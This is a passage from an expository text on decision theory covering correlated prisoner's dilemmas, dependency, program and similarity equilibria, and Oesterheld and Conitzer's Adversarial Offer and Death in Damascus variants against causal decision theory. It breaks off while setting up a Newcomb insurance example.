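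A harder example concerns identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, wakes twice to make the same choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, then each time Theodora wakes she cooperates with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

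Theodora would behave exactly this way if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

The best policy in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, for an expected payoff of 2.19. Causal decision theory permits this policy, meaning that if Dorothea expects to follow it, she has no causal reason to change. But it also permits her always to defect, since one vote for cooperating can't change the majority if all the other simulations defect. That policy gives 2.08. Causal decision theory even permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which gives 1.68, the lowest expected payoff of any policy.

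Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the player's policy, causal decision theory permits the best policy, given the right beliefs, though it may permit others too. This is not guaranteed if the behaviour can change abruptly, as it would with a partner who cooperates only when the player is certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues construct a case in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind make the best policy permissible.

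So the device can remove a causal theorist's objection to the best policy, but it may not give the theorist a reason to prefer that policy to a much worse one. With the device, a player influences either the real choice or the forecast, but not both, whereas in some other theories a player chooses the output of a program and so settles what every copy does at once.

### Why two prisoners are different

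Dorothea wants Dorothea's payoff even if she is only a simulation in Theodora's head. Two ordinary prisoners aren't like that. Suppose Alice and Sue are exact copies, and that one of them, waking in a cell, doesn't know which she is. The table shows what she gains by cooperating instead of defecting, with payoffs of a million and a thousand:

| What she wants | If she is Alice | If she is Sue | Average |
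|---|---|---|---|
| Money for whichever woman she is | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Money for Alice, whichever she is | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,500 |

Uncertainty about who she is doesn't by itself give her a causal reason to cooperate. She has one only if she might be Sue and, as Sue, would still want Alice to have the money. But then the two women would have a common goal, and Pettit regards a difference in goals as the one assumption about motives that the dilemma requires.

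Often Alice knows which twin she is. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear differently coloured shoes. If Alice can see that her shoes are red and knows that Sue's are blue, she knows that she isn't Sue. The colour doesn't affect how either of them reasons, so their choices are as correlated as before, but Alice no longer has a causal reason to cooperate. To restore that reason, Cooper and colleagues let players assign some probability to being in positions that contradict what they see. This keeps the mathematics general, but it is a lot to expect of a player who can see her own shoes.

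The device would apply more directly if Sue decided by running a simulation of Alice and copying its move. But a selfish Sue has no reason to copy the move. If the simulation cooperates, she can expect Alice to cooperate too, and she gets more by defecting.

### When a cooperator loses

Anyone who hopes to use the correlation to secure cooperation risks facing an accurate predictor who defects anyway. Suppose Sue forecasts Alice's move correctly 99 percent of the time because she is an excellent judge of character, but doesn't make decisions the way Alice does. A Newcomb predictor with the same record follows a rule that rewards Alice for cooperating, but Sue has no such rule, so she defects whatever she forecasts. Then q₁ is 0 and q₂ is 1, so Alice's choice is no evidence about Sue's.

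An evidential player who knew this would defect. But if Alice mistakes Sue's 99 percent for the reliability q, she expects 2.97 from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting, so she cooperates. She then gets 0 and Sue gets 5.

Sue might also pretend to think like Alice. Suppose that 40 percent of the people who seem to be Alice's twins are genuine and the rest are impostors who always defect. Using the formula for strangers, with *w* = 0.4 and *c* = 0, Alice expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. She therefore goes on cooperating even if she knows these figures, and the impostors collect 5 each time they meet her or one of her genuine twins. A causal theorist would add that, as long as the genuine twins cooperate, any one of them could average 2.6 by defecting. With payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars, an evidential Alice would cooperate even if only one apparent twin in 500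 were genuine, because she would expect $2,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting.

To tell whether Sue is a twin or an impostor, Alice needs to know what Sue did in earlier games after forecasting that the other player would cooperate. A list of Sue's correct forecasts wouldn't help, because a twin and an impostor could have the same record.

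## Finding stable outcomes when players expect to decide alike

So far Alice has taken q₁ and q₂ as given and chosen her best move. Sue is doing the same, so each player's estimates have to fit what the other will decide. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, an outcome in which no player has reason to change their move once everyone expects it.

The usual kind of stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma because defecting dominates.

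This check assumes that strategies change one at a time, which two people who expect to decide alike have reason to doubt. Four other checks let the players' choices change together. Mutual cooperation can be stable under all four, but the explanation for why Sue's move would change with Alice's differs among them.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts with a probability for each of the four outcomes. These probabilities determine q₁ and q₂, and so the evidential value of each move. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every move that a player makes with positive probability has the highest evidential value available to that player. For every such move *a* and every alternative *a′*,

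Σ P(*b* | *a*) × u(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a′*) × u(*a′*, *b*)

where *b* runs over the other player's moves. Spohn is among those who deny that players can assign probabilities to their own current choices, so he takes the probability of a player's move to be what other people believe about that player.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3q₁ and defecting is worth 5 − 4q₂. If both moves have positive probability, they must be equally good, so 3q₁ + 4q₂ = 5. For example, if each player cooperates half the time and their moves match five times in seven, either move is worth about 2.14.

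Mutual cooperation is harder to check because, if nobody ever defects, the probability that Sue defects given that Alice does is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a series of distributions that approach mutual cooperation but give every outcome some probability. Suppose both players defect with probability 0.01, each of the two unequal outcomes has probability 0.0001, and both players cooperate the rest of the time. A defector then meets another defector 99 percent of the time, so defecting is worth about 1.04, while cooperating is worth almost 3. As the small probabilities shrink towards zero, the value of defecting approaches 1 and the value of cooperating approaches 3. Cooperating is better throughout the series, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

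A weaker link is also enough. Defecting is worth no more than 3 as long as q₂ is at least one half, meaning that a rare defector would be at least as likely to meet a defector as a cooperator.

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. It is stable if a rare cooperator would meet another cooperator at most a third of the time. Spohn considers Lawrence Davis's symmetry argument too quick because it doesn't rule out mutual defection, but Spohn's own definition doesn't either. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out that cooperation becomes the only rational choice under an extra rule, which requires players to pick an equilibrium that nobody can improve on without making someone worse off. They leave open how players should choose among equilibria in general.

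Correlation alone doesn't produce this result. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974), a mediator draws a pair of moves at random and tells each player only their own move. Each player then considers disobeying, assuming the other follows instructions. If Alice is told to cooperate, she may infer that Sue was too, but she would still get 5 by defecting. The only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In Spohn's definition, by contrast, Alice's estimate of Sue's move changes when Alice considers a different move of her own.

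### Spohn's causal reading

Spohn admits that his equilibria look like "causal nonsense", since each player's move seems to depend on the other's. He had the idea more than twenty years before the 2007 paper but put it aside because he doubted it made sense. In *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he still sided with causal decision theory and accepted, "for the time being", that a rational player defects in a single round and takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

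Spohn's later answer is that the two moves have a common cause. He and his co-authors imagine that the prisoners have committed crimes together for years, and that each one's beliefs and desires influenced the other's over that time. These states of mind now cause their choices. Separating the prisoners doesn't undo this history, so their choices can be correlated without either choice influencing the other.

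Some causal theorists would object that a choice counts as an intervention, which cuts the act off from whatever would otherwise have caused it. Alice's choice could then be evidence only about its own effects. Spohn and colleagues reply that decision theory explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires, so it can't treat their choices as uncaused.

In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) builds this into the theory by including the player's present and future decision situations in the causal picture. He uses the approach to justify first drinking the toxin in the toxin puzzle, then taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and then cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 2007 paper, he describes the prisoners as free to keep the link between them and cooperate, or to break it and defect.

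The account explains well how the correlation could arise, but it is less convincing as a causal reason to cooperate. In the toxin puzzle, the player's state of mind determines whether they get the money, but when Alice decides in her cell, her state of mind can no longer affect Sue's. If Sue is going to cooperate, Alice gains 2 by defecting.

### Perfect prediction

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends Hofstadter's superrationality to games in which the players' positions differ. He assumes that the players correctly predict the outcome, and would have done so whatever the outcome had been. He also assumes that they are rational, and would have been whatever they had chosen. He considers only games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes and nobody randomises. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

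The solution, which Fourny calls the perfectly transparent equilibrium, is whatever survives this procedure:

1. For each of a player's moves, find the worst payoff it could bring.
2. Take the best of these worst payoffs. The player can guarantee themselves this much.
3. Do the same for the other player, then strike out every outcome that gives either player less than their guarantee.
4. Repeat with the outcomes that remain, ignoring any move that has none left, until nothing more drops out.

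In the prisoner's dilemma this takes two rounds. The players' positions are the same, so one set of figures is enough:

| Round | Worst payoff from cooperating | Worst payoff from defecting | Guarantee | Outcomes struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The two in which only one player cooperates |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Mutual defection |

The first round is uncontroversial. If Alice foresaw that she would cooperate and get 0, she would defect instead and get at least 1, whatever Sue did.

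The second round depends on Fourny's assumptions. Suppose both women are going to defect, and Alice asks what would have happened if she had cooperated. Fourny assumes that she would still have been rational and would have foreseen the outcome. The first round showed that no rational player cooperates while foreseeing a payoff of 0, so Sue would have cooperated too. Alice would have got 3 instead of 1, so it is irrational for her to defect.

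Fourny proves that there is never more than one solution, and that no other outcome is better for both players. But some games, such as Chicken, have no solution. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. If both go straight they get 0 each, and if both swerve they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

Swerving guarantees each driver 1, so the first round eliminates the crash. Going straight then always gives 3, which raises each driver's guarantee to 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the second round eliminates all the remaining outcomes. If Hofstadter's players couldn't randomise, they would both swerve. Fourny's players are each entitled to assume that the other will swerve, but these assumptions can't both be true. Fourny also tested 12 million games with three moves for each player, and about a quarter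 had no solution.

Fourny presents the reasoning as a third decision theory, neither causal nor evidential. Like causal theorists, he asks what would happen if a player chose differently, but he doesn't assume that everything the choice doesn't cause would stay the same. He therefore accepts a claim that causal theorists reject, that if Alice were to cooperate, Sue would too. He defends this by comparing the players to entangled particles, where a different measurement on one side would have meant a different result on the other, although neither causes the other. Even if this is the right way to describe particles, it doesn't show that two prisoners are related in the same way.

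He adds that the players only need to believe the two assumptions, which don't have to be true. This makes the theory easier to apply to real people but riskier for them to follow, because a player who is wrong about the other may cooperate and get 0.

### Programs that read each other

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found a way for players to cooperate in a single round without any special theory of choice. Each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. The program Howard and McAfee proposed cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

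If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. If only one does, that player's program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so submitting this program is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

The program defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character, so two players who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would get 1 each. Running the other program to see what it does doesn't solve this problem, because if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

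In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues study programs that look for proofs instead. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. If both cooperate, each has a proof that the other cooperates, and if both defect, neither has one. Both possibilities seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. It concerns formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. The argument then goes as follows:

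1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose there is a proof of X. Then there is a proof that the first program cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. The first program cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, and the second cooperates if there is a proof that the first does. So both cooperate, and X is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a proof that if there is a proof of X, then X is true.
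5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of X.
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Step 2 only supposes that there is a proof, but Löb's theorem then implies that one actually exists. The programs don't have to search forever, since checking only proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough. The two programs can also be written in different languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic.

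If the arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No program can therefore get more than 3 against FairBot, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, getting 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a second program, PrudentBot, that corrects this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators.

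Program equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Sue submits a program that always defects, Alice can get no more than 1, so two such programs are in equilibrium too.

### Similarity equilibria

Proof-based programs need access to each other's code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses only one number, the similarity *b*, to model how language models reason when told how similar the other player is. Suppose both players start with the same strategy and one considers changing it. That player believes the other will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, given these probabilities, no change would make the player better off.

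If *b* is 0, this is the test for a Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the players always change together, so the only stable strategies are those that give the highest payoff when both players follow them.

To solve the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players cooperate with probability *x* and one of them considers changing to *y*. The other will then cooperate with probability *z* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*, and the first player's expected payoff is

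1 − *y* + 4*z* − *yz*

For a very small change in *y*, starting from *y* = *x*, this payoff rises or falls at the rate

4*b* − 1 − (1 + *b*)*x*

If the rate is positive, the player gains by cooperating slightly more often, and if it is negative, by cooperating slightly less often. It is enough to check small changes, because the payoff never curves upwards as *y* changes. When nobody cooperates, *x* is 0 and the rate is 4*b* − 1, so universal defection is stable up to *b* = 1/4. When everybody cooperates, *x* is 1 and the rate is 3*b* − 2, so universal cooperation is stable from *b* = 2/3. In between, the rate is zero when each player cooperates with probability

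*x* = (4*b* − 1) / (1 + *b*)

| Similarity *b* | Probability that each player cooperates | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.86 |
| 0.67 or more | 1 | 3 |

If players could consider only a complete switch from one move to the other, the limits would be 1/3 and 1/2 instead. Universal cooperation is harder to sustain when players can also consider defecting occasionally. Suppose a player plans to defect one time in a hundred. The player gains 2 on those occasions, but with probability *b* the other player adopts the same plan, and the first player then loses 3 one time in a hundred. The plan is worthwhile if 2 is greater than 3*b*, so a similarity of 0.6 isn't enough to deter it. A complete switch is less attractive because, if the other player follows, both always defect and the first player never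 gets the 5.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which Kundu and colleagues use in most of their experiments, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. The limits then coincide at 1/2, and players have a reason to randomise only at exactly that value. With Lewis's amounts of a million and a thousand, the limit is 0.001.

### Why *b* and q have different thresholds

The limits of 1/4 and 2/3 differ from the evidential threshold of 5/7, or 0.714, for the same payoffs because the limits are for *b*, while the threshold is for the reliability *q*, which also counts moves that match by chance. If Sue decides by tossing a coin, she matches Alice's move half the time, so *q* is 0.5, but *b* is 0.

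For a player who considers switching completely to one move or the other,

- q₁ = *b* + (1 − *b*)*x*
- q₂ = 1 − (1 − *b*)*x*

Adding q₁ and q₂ and subtracting 1 leaves *b*, so *b* is the same gap that measured how much a player's choice revealed about the other's. If the reliability is 5/7 for both moves, the gap is 3/7, or about 0.43. At that similarity, the formula for *x* gives exactly one half, the only value at which q₁ and q₂ are equal (unless *b* is 1). The two calculations therefore agree where they describe the same situation.

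Elsewhere the two reliabilities differ, because the other player's usual behaviour also matters. If everybody normally cooperates, q₁ is 1 and q₂ is *b*. Switching completely to defection then brings no gain once *b* reaches one half, which is also the condition for mutual cooperation to be a dependency equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues' limit is higher only because they also allow for occasional defection.

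A player told that the other is "70 percent similar" therefore needs to know what the figure measures. If it is the chance that the other would make the same change of strategy, it is above the 2/3 threshold and supports full cooperation. If it is the chance that their moves will match, whichever move the player makes, it is just below the 0.714 threshold, and an evidential player should defect.

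Similarity equilibria don't always exist. Every symmetric game with two players and two moves has at least one, but Kundu and colleagues construct a game with three moves that has none for any *b* between 0 and 1. As in rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one of the others. Players who choose the same move get 1 each, and a player who beats the other gets 2. Randomising isn't stable. Neither is any shared move, since switching to the move that beats it has an expected payoff of 2 − *b*, which is more than 1.

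### What a causal theorist can accept

Suppose Alice and Sue are both going to cooperate, and Alice considers defecting. The checks give different answers about what she would get:

| Check | Alice's payoff from defecting | What happens to Sue's move |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | It stays the same |
| Dependency equilibrium | 5 − 4q₂ | Alice's defecting is evidence that Sue defects too |
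| Perfect prediction | 1 | Sue would have foreseen a different outcome and defected |
| Program equilibrium, against FairBot | 1 | Sue's program reads Alice's new program and defects |
| Similarity equilibrium | 5 − 4*b* | Sue may make the same change |

A causal theorist can accept the program equilibrium entirely. Alice's choice of program affects what Sue's program does, so Alice has a causal reason not to submit a program that defects. A selfish Sue also has a reason to submit a program that responds to Alice's. She had no such reason when she could secretly simulate Alice and then do as she liked. But this game differs from the original, in which the prisoners can't inspect each other's reasoning and so have no such influence, however alike they are.

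A causal theorist can accept the common cause behind a dependency equilibrium and the resulting values of q₁ and q₂. They reject only the use of these values to rank Alice's moves. Spohn and colleagues say that dependency equilibria build on evidential decision theory as Nash equilibria build on causal decision theory, but they don't think that using dependency equilibria requires accepting evidential decision theory.

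A causal theorist can accept that Sue predicts Alice accurately, as they do with Newcomb's predictor. But Fourny also insists that Sue's prediction would still have been right if Alice had defected, whereas a causal theorist would say it would have been wrong. No record of successful predictions can settle this, because the record contains only what the players actually did.

Kundu and colleagues concede that a causal theorist who regards similarity as a mere correlation will defect whatever the value of *b*. Such a theorist could use *b* only if Alice's change of strategy influenced Sue's, for example because Sue might see and copy it.

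Even in the program game, a causal theorist has a reason to cooperate only if the rules ensure that the program Sue's program reads is the one that makes Alice's move. If Alice could submit FairBot and then override it, she would get 5 by defecting. Sue could do the same, and they would be back in the original dilemma.

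## Protecting a player from a predictor who sets the terms

Newcomb's predictor only gives money away. Players who take both boxes may miss out on a million, but they don't lose any money they already had. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) replace the predictor with a trader who wants to make a profit. They describe an offer that a causal player accepts even though it loses the player money on average and refusing it would cost nothing. They think this matters more in practice than missing a million. Hardly anyone will face Newcomb's boxes, but a trader who could make money from causal players would have a reason to look for such players.

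### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers a player two boxes at $1 each, and the player may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the player would do and put $3 in each box she expected the player not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The player cares only about the expected amount of money and cannot randomize in a way the seller couldn't foresee.

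| | Forecast: first box | Forecast: second box | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player buys the first box | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| The player buys the second box | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| The player buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No option dominates, so a causal player needs probabilities for the forecasts. Let *p*₁ be the player's probability that the seller predicted the first box, and *p*₂ the probability for the second. The first box contains $3 with probability 1 − *p*₁ and the second with probability 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one box contains $3 with probability one half or more. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so buying it seems to bring an expected profit of at least $0.50.

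Whichever box the player buys, though, the seller has probably predicted that choice. The box has only a 0.25 chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average, and the player loses an average of $0.25 to the seller. An evidential player uses these figures from the start and buys nothing.

A causal player knows all this too, and can foresee that once they have paid, they will agree with the seller that the box is worth less than a dollar. But when they choose, they use the probabilities they had before taking their own choice into account.

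The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. A causal player will buy one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing, and any improvement on that is enough if she adjusts the prize. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. One box then seems worth at least $1.05 to the player, but the box the player buys contains about $0.95 on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

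### A sure loss in two steps

The two theories disagree about how to calculate an expected payoff, so a causal theorist might not be troubled by an expected loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the story. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the player that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if they pay her $0.20. The player can't commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

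Turning down both offers would cost nothing. But on Monday, a causal player treats Tuesday's choice as a fact to predict. They expect to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay a sure $0.20 to avoid it.

A Dutch book is a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Decision theorists often use Dutch books to show that someone's beliefs or preferences are incoherent, and some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility take this form. Causal decision theory is a version of expected utility theory, so its supporters can't easily dismiss such arguments.

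They can reply that people may reasonably see things differently at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor examines them, causal players would pay to be bound to take one box, but they would not pay afterwards, when they can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this reply for Newcomb's problem, but players lose no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday. The only change is that a future choice has become a present one.

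Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* gives another example. A predictor has scanned the player's brain to determine which of two boxes they will eventually take, and has put $1,000,000 in the other. The player can take a box now, or accept $1,000 to wait five minutes before choosing. A causal player thinks at least one box has an even chance of holding the million if they take it now, but expects to pick the empty one if they wait. They therefore decline the $1,000 and end up with $1,000 less than if they had waited.

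### Tossing a coin

The seller profits only because she can predict the player, so an obvious defence is to be unpredictable. If she has put $3 in one of the boxes and the player tosses a coin to decide which to buy, the player finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average.

But causal decision theory never gives the player a reason to prefer tossing the coin. The expected payoff from tossing is the average of the payoffs from the two boxes, so it can't be higher than the payoff from the better one. At most, the player is indifferent. A player who settles ties alphabetically will buy box A every time, without violating causal decision theory. And some players can't randomise, such as a deterministic program whose code the seller has read.

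The seller can also respond to the coin by leaving both boxes empty for anyone she predicts will toss one, because the decision to toss a coin may be as predictable as any other. A player who tosses the coin then loses $1. But the seller doesn't always profit, since a player who suspects that both boxes are empty has a causal reason to buy neither.

The seller does better to watch the player and empty the boxes if they toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so a causal player won't do it. If they don't toss, at least one box still contains money, so they face the original offer and buy a box. A causal theorist may doubt that the seller could realistically detect randomising, especially if it happens in the player's head. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why this should be harder than predicting a choice.

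### Death in Damascus

The coin defence goes back to a story Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. A man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death wrote the place in an appointment book weeks ago, based on an almost perfect prediction of where the man would be. If the man is in the other city, he survives.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0. If the man starts out 60 percent sure that the book says Damascus, the causal value of going to Aleppo is 6 and that of staying is 4. So he sets off for Aleppo. But as he becomes surer that he will go there, he also becomes surer that the book says Aleppo. The causal value of each city is approximately

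U(city) = 10 × (1 − P(he ends up in that city))

So the city he is more likely to choose always looks worse. Similarly, players in Newcomb's problem expect less money as they become surer that they will take both boxes. But taking both is always worth $1,000 more than taking one, so they have no reason to change their minds.

Following Skyrms, many causal theorists think the man should adjust his inclinations until the two cities look equally good, which here means even odds. If the journey to Aleppo costs a thousandth of what his life is worth, the cities look equally good when his chance of staying is 50.05 percent. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares object that he is still certain Death will find him, yet he calculates the value of staying as if Death's location had nothing to do with his own.

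*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) points out that an evidential player stays in Damascus, because he expects to die in either city and staying saves him the journey. Huttegger's account reconciles evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem by showing how reflection leads evidential players to take both boxes, but *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that the account needs further and more questionable assumptions here.

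*Death in Damascus*, an article on the website LessWrong, shows how a dealer could profit. While choosing a city, the man can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At even odds the ticket seems worth $5.50, so he buys it. Once he has chosen, he is sure that Death has foreseen his choice and that the ticket is worthless, so he sells it back for one cent.

### Dicing with Death

In 2014 Ahmed added a merchant to the story, in a paper called "Dicing with Death". For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to decide where the man goes, and Death can't predict how it will land. Let *d* be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. The causal values are

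- Going to Aleppo: 10*d*
- Staying in Damascus: 10 × (1 − *d*)
- Tossing the coin: 5 − the fee

The values for the two cities add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5. A causal player therefore never pays for the coin, however small the fee. An evidential player pays, because the coin raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends the causal player. Someone who has reached even odds between the cities can't tell which one they will choose, so their own choice already works like a coin toss and they needn't buy a coin. Lu also doubts that Death could predict the choice, because the person's past behaviour reveals little about what they will do in such an unusual situation, and a simulation of their reasoning would get stuck at the same even odds.

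To weaken the appeal of the coin, Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that chooses a side at random but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker until the last moment, the gadget makes the kicker's movements useless as a guide, so it is worth using. But if the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, the gadget can't affect where he dives. Lu thinks the kicker shouldn't use it then, and that Death is like the goalkeeper with his eyes shut.

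The comparison explains why a causal theorist refuses the coin, but it won't persuade anyone who notices that kickers score half the time with the gadget and one time in a hundred without it. Lu accepts that causal players will do badly if the story is possible, but argues that it is impossible. This argument has a gap, because someone else may be able to foresee how a player will settle a tie even when the player can't. For example, if a program always picks the first item on a list, anyone who has read its code knows what it will do.

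*Dicing with death*, a blog post by another supporter of causal decision theory, accepts that the result depends on what Death can predict. It gives these average payoffs:

| What Death can predict | Causal player | Evidential player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the player settles a tie | 5 | 5 − the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the player settles a tie | 0 | 5 − the fee |
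| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. The post suggests that even with that row, causal decision theory doesn't require the man to remain undecided, since that would mean certain death. But the theory doesn't allow him to choose either city or the coin, because as soon as he is sure of any of these, another option looks better. The post calls this "a little awkward" and suggests a further rule for such cases, under which tossing the coin would be the best option. That rule would save the man, but only by adding to causal decision theory.

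### Choosing only what one could endorse afterwards

Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal value once the player knows that they will make it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice.

In the Adversarial Offer, a player who knows which option they will choose always prefers a different one. A player who knows they will buy the first box thinks it has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, while the second has at least a 75 percent chance, so they would rather buy the second. Likewise, a player who knows they will buy the second box would rather buy the first. A player who knows they will buy nothing thinks each box has at least a 75 percent chance of containing $3 and is therefore worth at least $2.25, so they would rather buy one.

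If the player can use a coin that the seller can't predict, tossing it to choose between the boxes is ratifiable. But it stops being ratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty for people she expects to toss a coin, because a player who knows they will toss it expects to find nothing and would rather keep their dollar. The player could try to hide that they are randomising, but then the defence again depends on the seller being unable to predict them.

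### Committing in advance

A commitment made before the seller's prediction could influence what she puts in the boxes, but by Monday she has already made the prediction. A causal player who could commit on Monday would commit to buying whichever box they then thought more likely to contain money, for the same reasons that apply on Tuesday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal decision theory in which the player follows the plan they would have chosen before the first decision, without needing a real commitment. Buying nothing on Tuesday is $0.20 better than paying to cancel the offer, whatever is in the boxes, so this player never pays the $0.20 and avoids the sure loss. But the plan may still be to buy a box, and if the seller makes only the single offer, the player still loses $0.25 on average.

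The rule also makes irrelevant events matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On Thursday they would have wanted to commit to taking one box, so under the rule they take one. Without the peppermint, their first decision comes on Saturday, after the prediction, so they take both. The rule's implications are also unclear if the player's wife makes the Monday decision. If the couple share a bank account and both reason causally, she will pay the $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes.

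### Declining to trade

The simplest protection is to buy nothing, but a causal player needs a reason to, and one possible reason is caution. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells describe a similar case in which causal decision theory recommends a gamble even though a safe option is available. Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* and shows that the theory recommends the gamble only to players who are neutral about risk. Causal theorists can therefore accept risk aversion and play safe, or they can say that risk aversion is irrational and that wanting the safe option is a mistake.

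In the Adversarial Offer, a player who is risk-averse enough to refuse an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 will keep their money. But risk aversion gives less protection against better predictors. A seller who is right 99 percent of the time could put $90 in each box that she expects the player not to buy. One box would then seem to offer at least an even chance of gaining $89, with a possible loss of only $1, and few people are cautious enough to refuse that. The box the player bought would contain $0.90 on average, which is less than its $1 price.

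Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the player could also consider several sets of probabilities instead of settling on one, including a set in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second box is. The player judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, so neither box seems worth a dollar. This player still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, since taking both is better whatever the probabilities are.

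This is the most successful defence, but it gives up part of ordinary expected utility theory. With a single set of probabilities, at least one of the two boxes must look like a good buy, and the pessimist rejects both. They would also turn down a seller who couldn't predict anything and had hidden $3 in one of the boxes, if they had no idea how she chose which box to use. Buying a box at random would have gained them $0.50 on average.

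*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* instead changes the meaning of "cause". It describes a bandit problem, in which a player learns by trial which of several options gives the best reward. The problem traps causal players who think of causes as physical processes ordered in time. A player who defines causes by what can vary from their own point of view avoids the trap. Lewis might not count this approach as causal decision theory, because he relied on the contents of the box already being fixed.

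Finally, causal theorists can't easily reply that their theory isn't meant for players whom others can predict, because Newcomb's problem is about such a player and they regard it as a case that the theory gets right.

### Newcomb insurance

Neal questions whether a predictor could carry out such schemes at all. His example is a two-stage problem of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance. The player first takes one box or both. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one box, and the transparent box is always empty. Before looking inside, the player has to bet on the forecast. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

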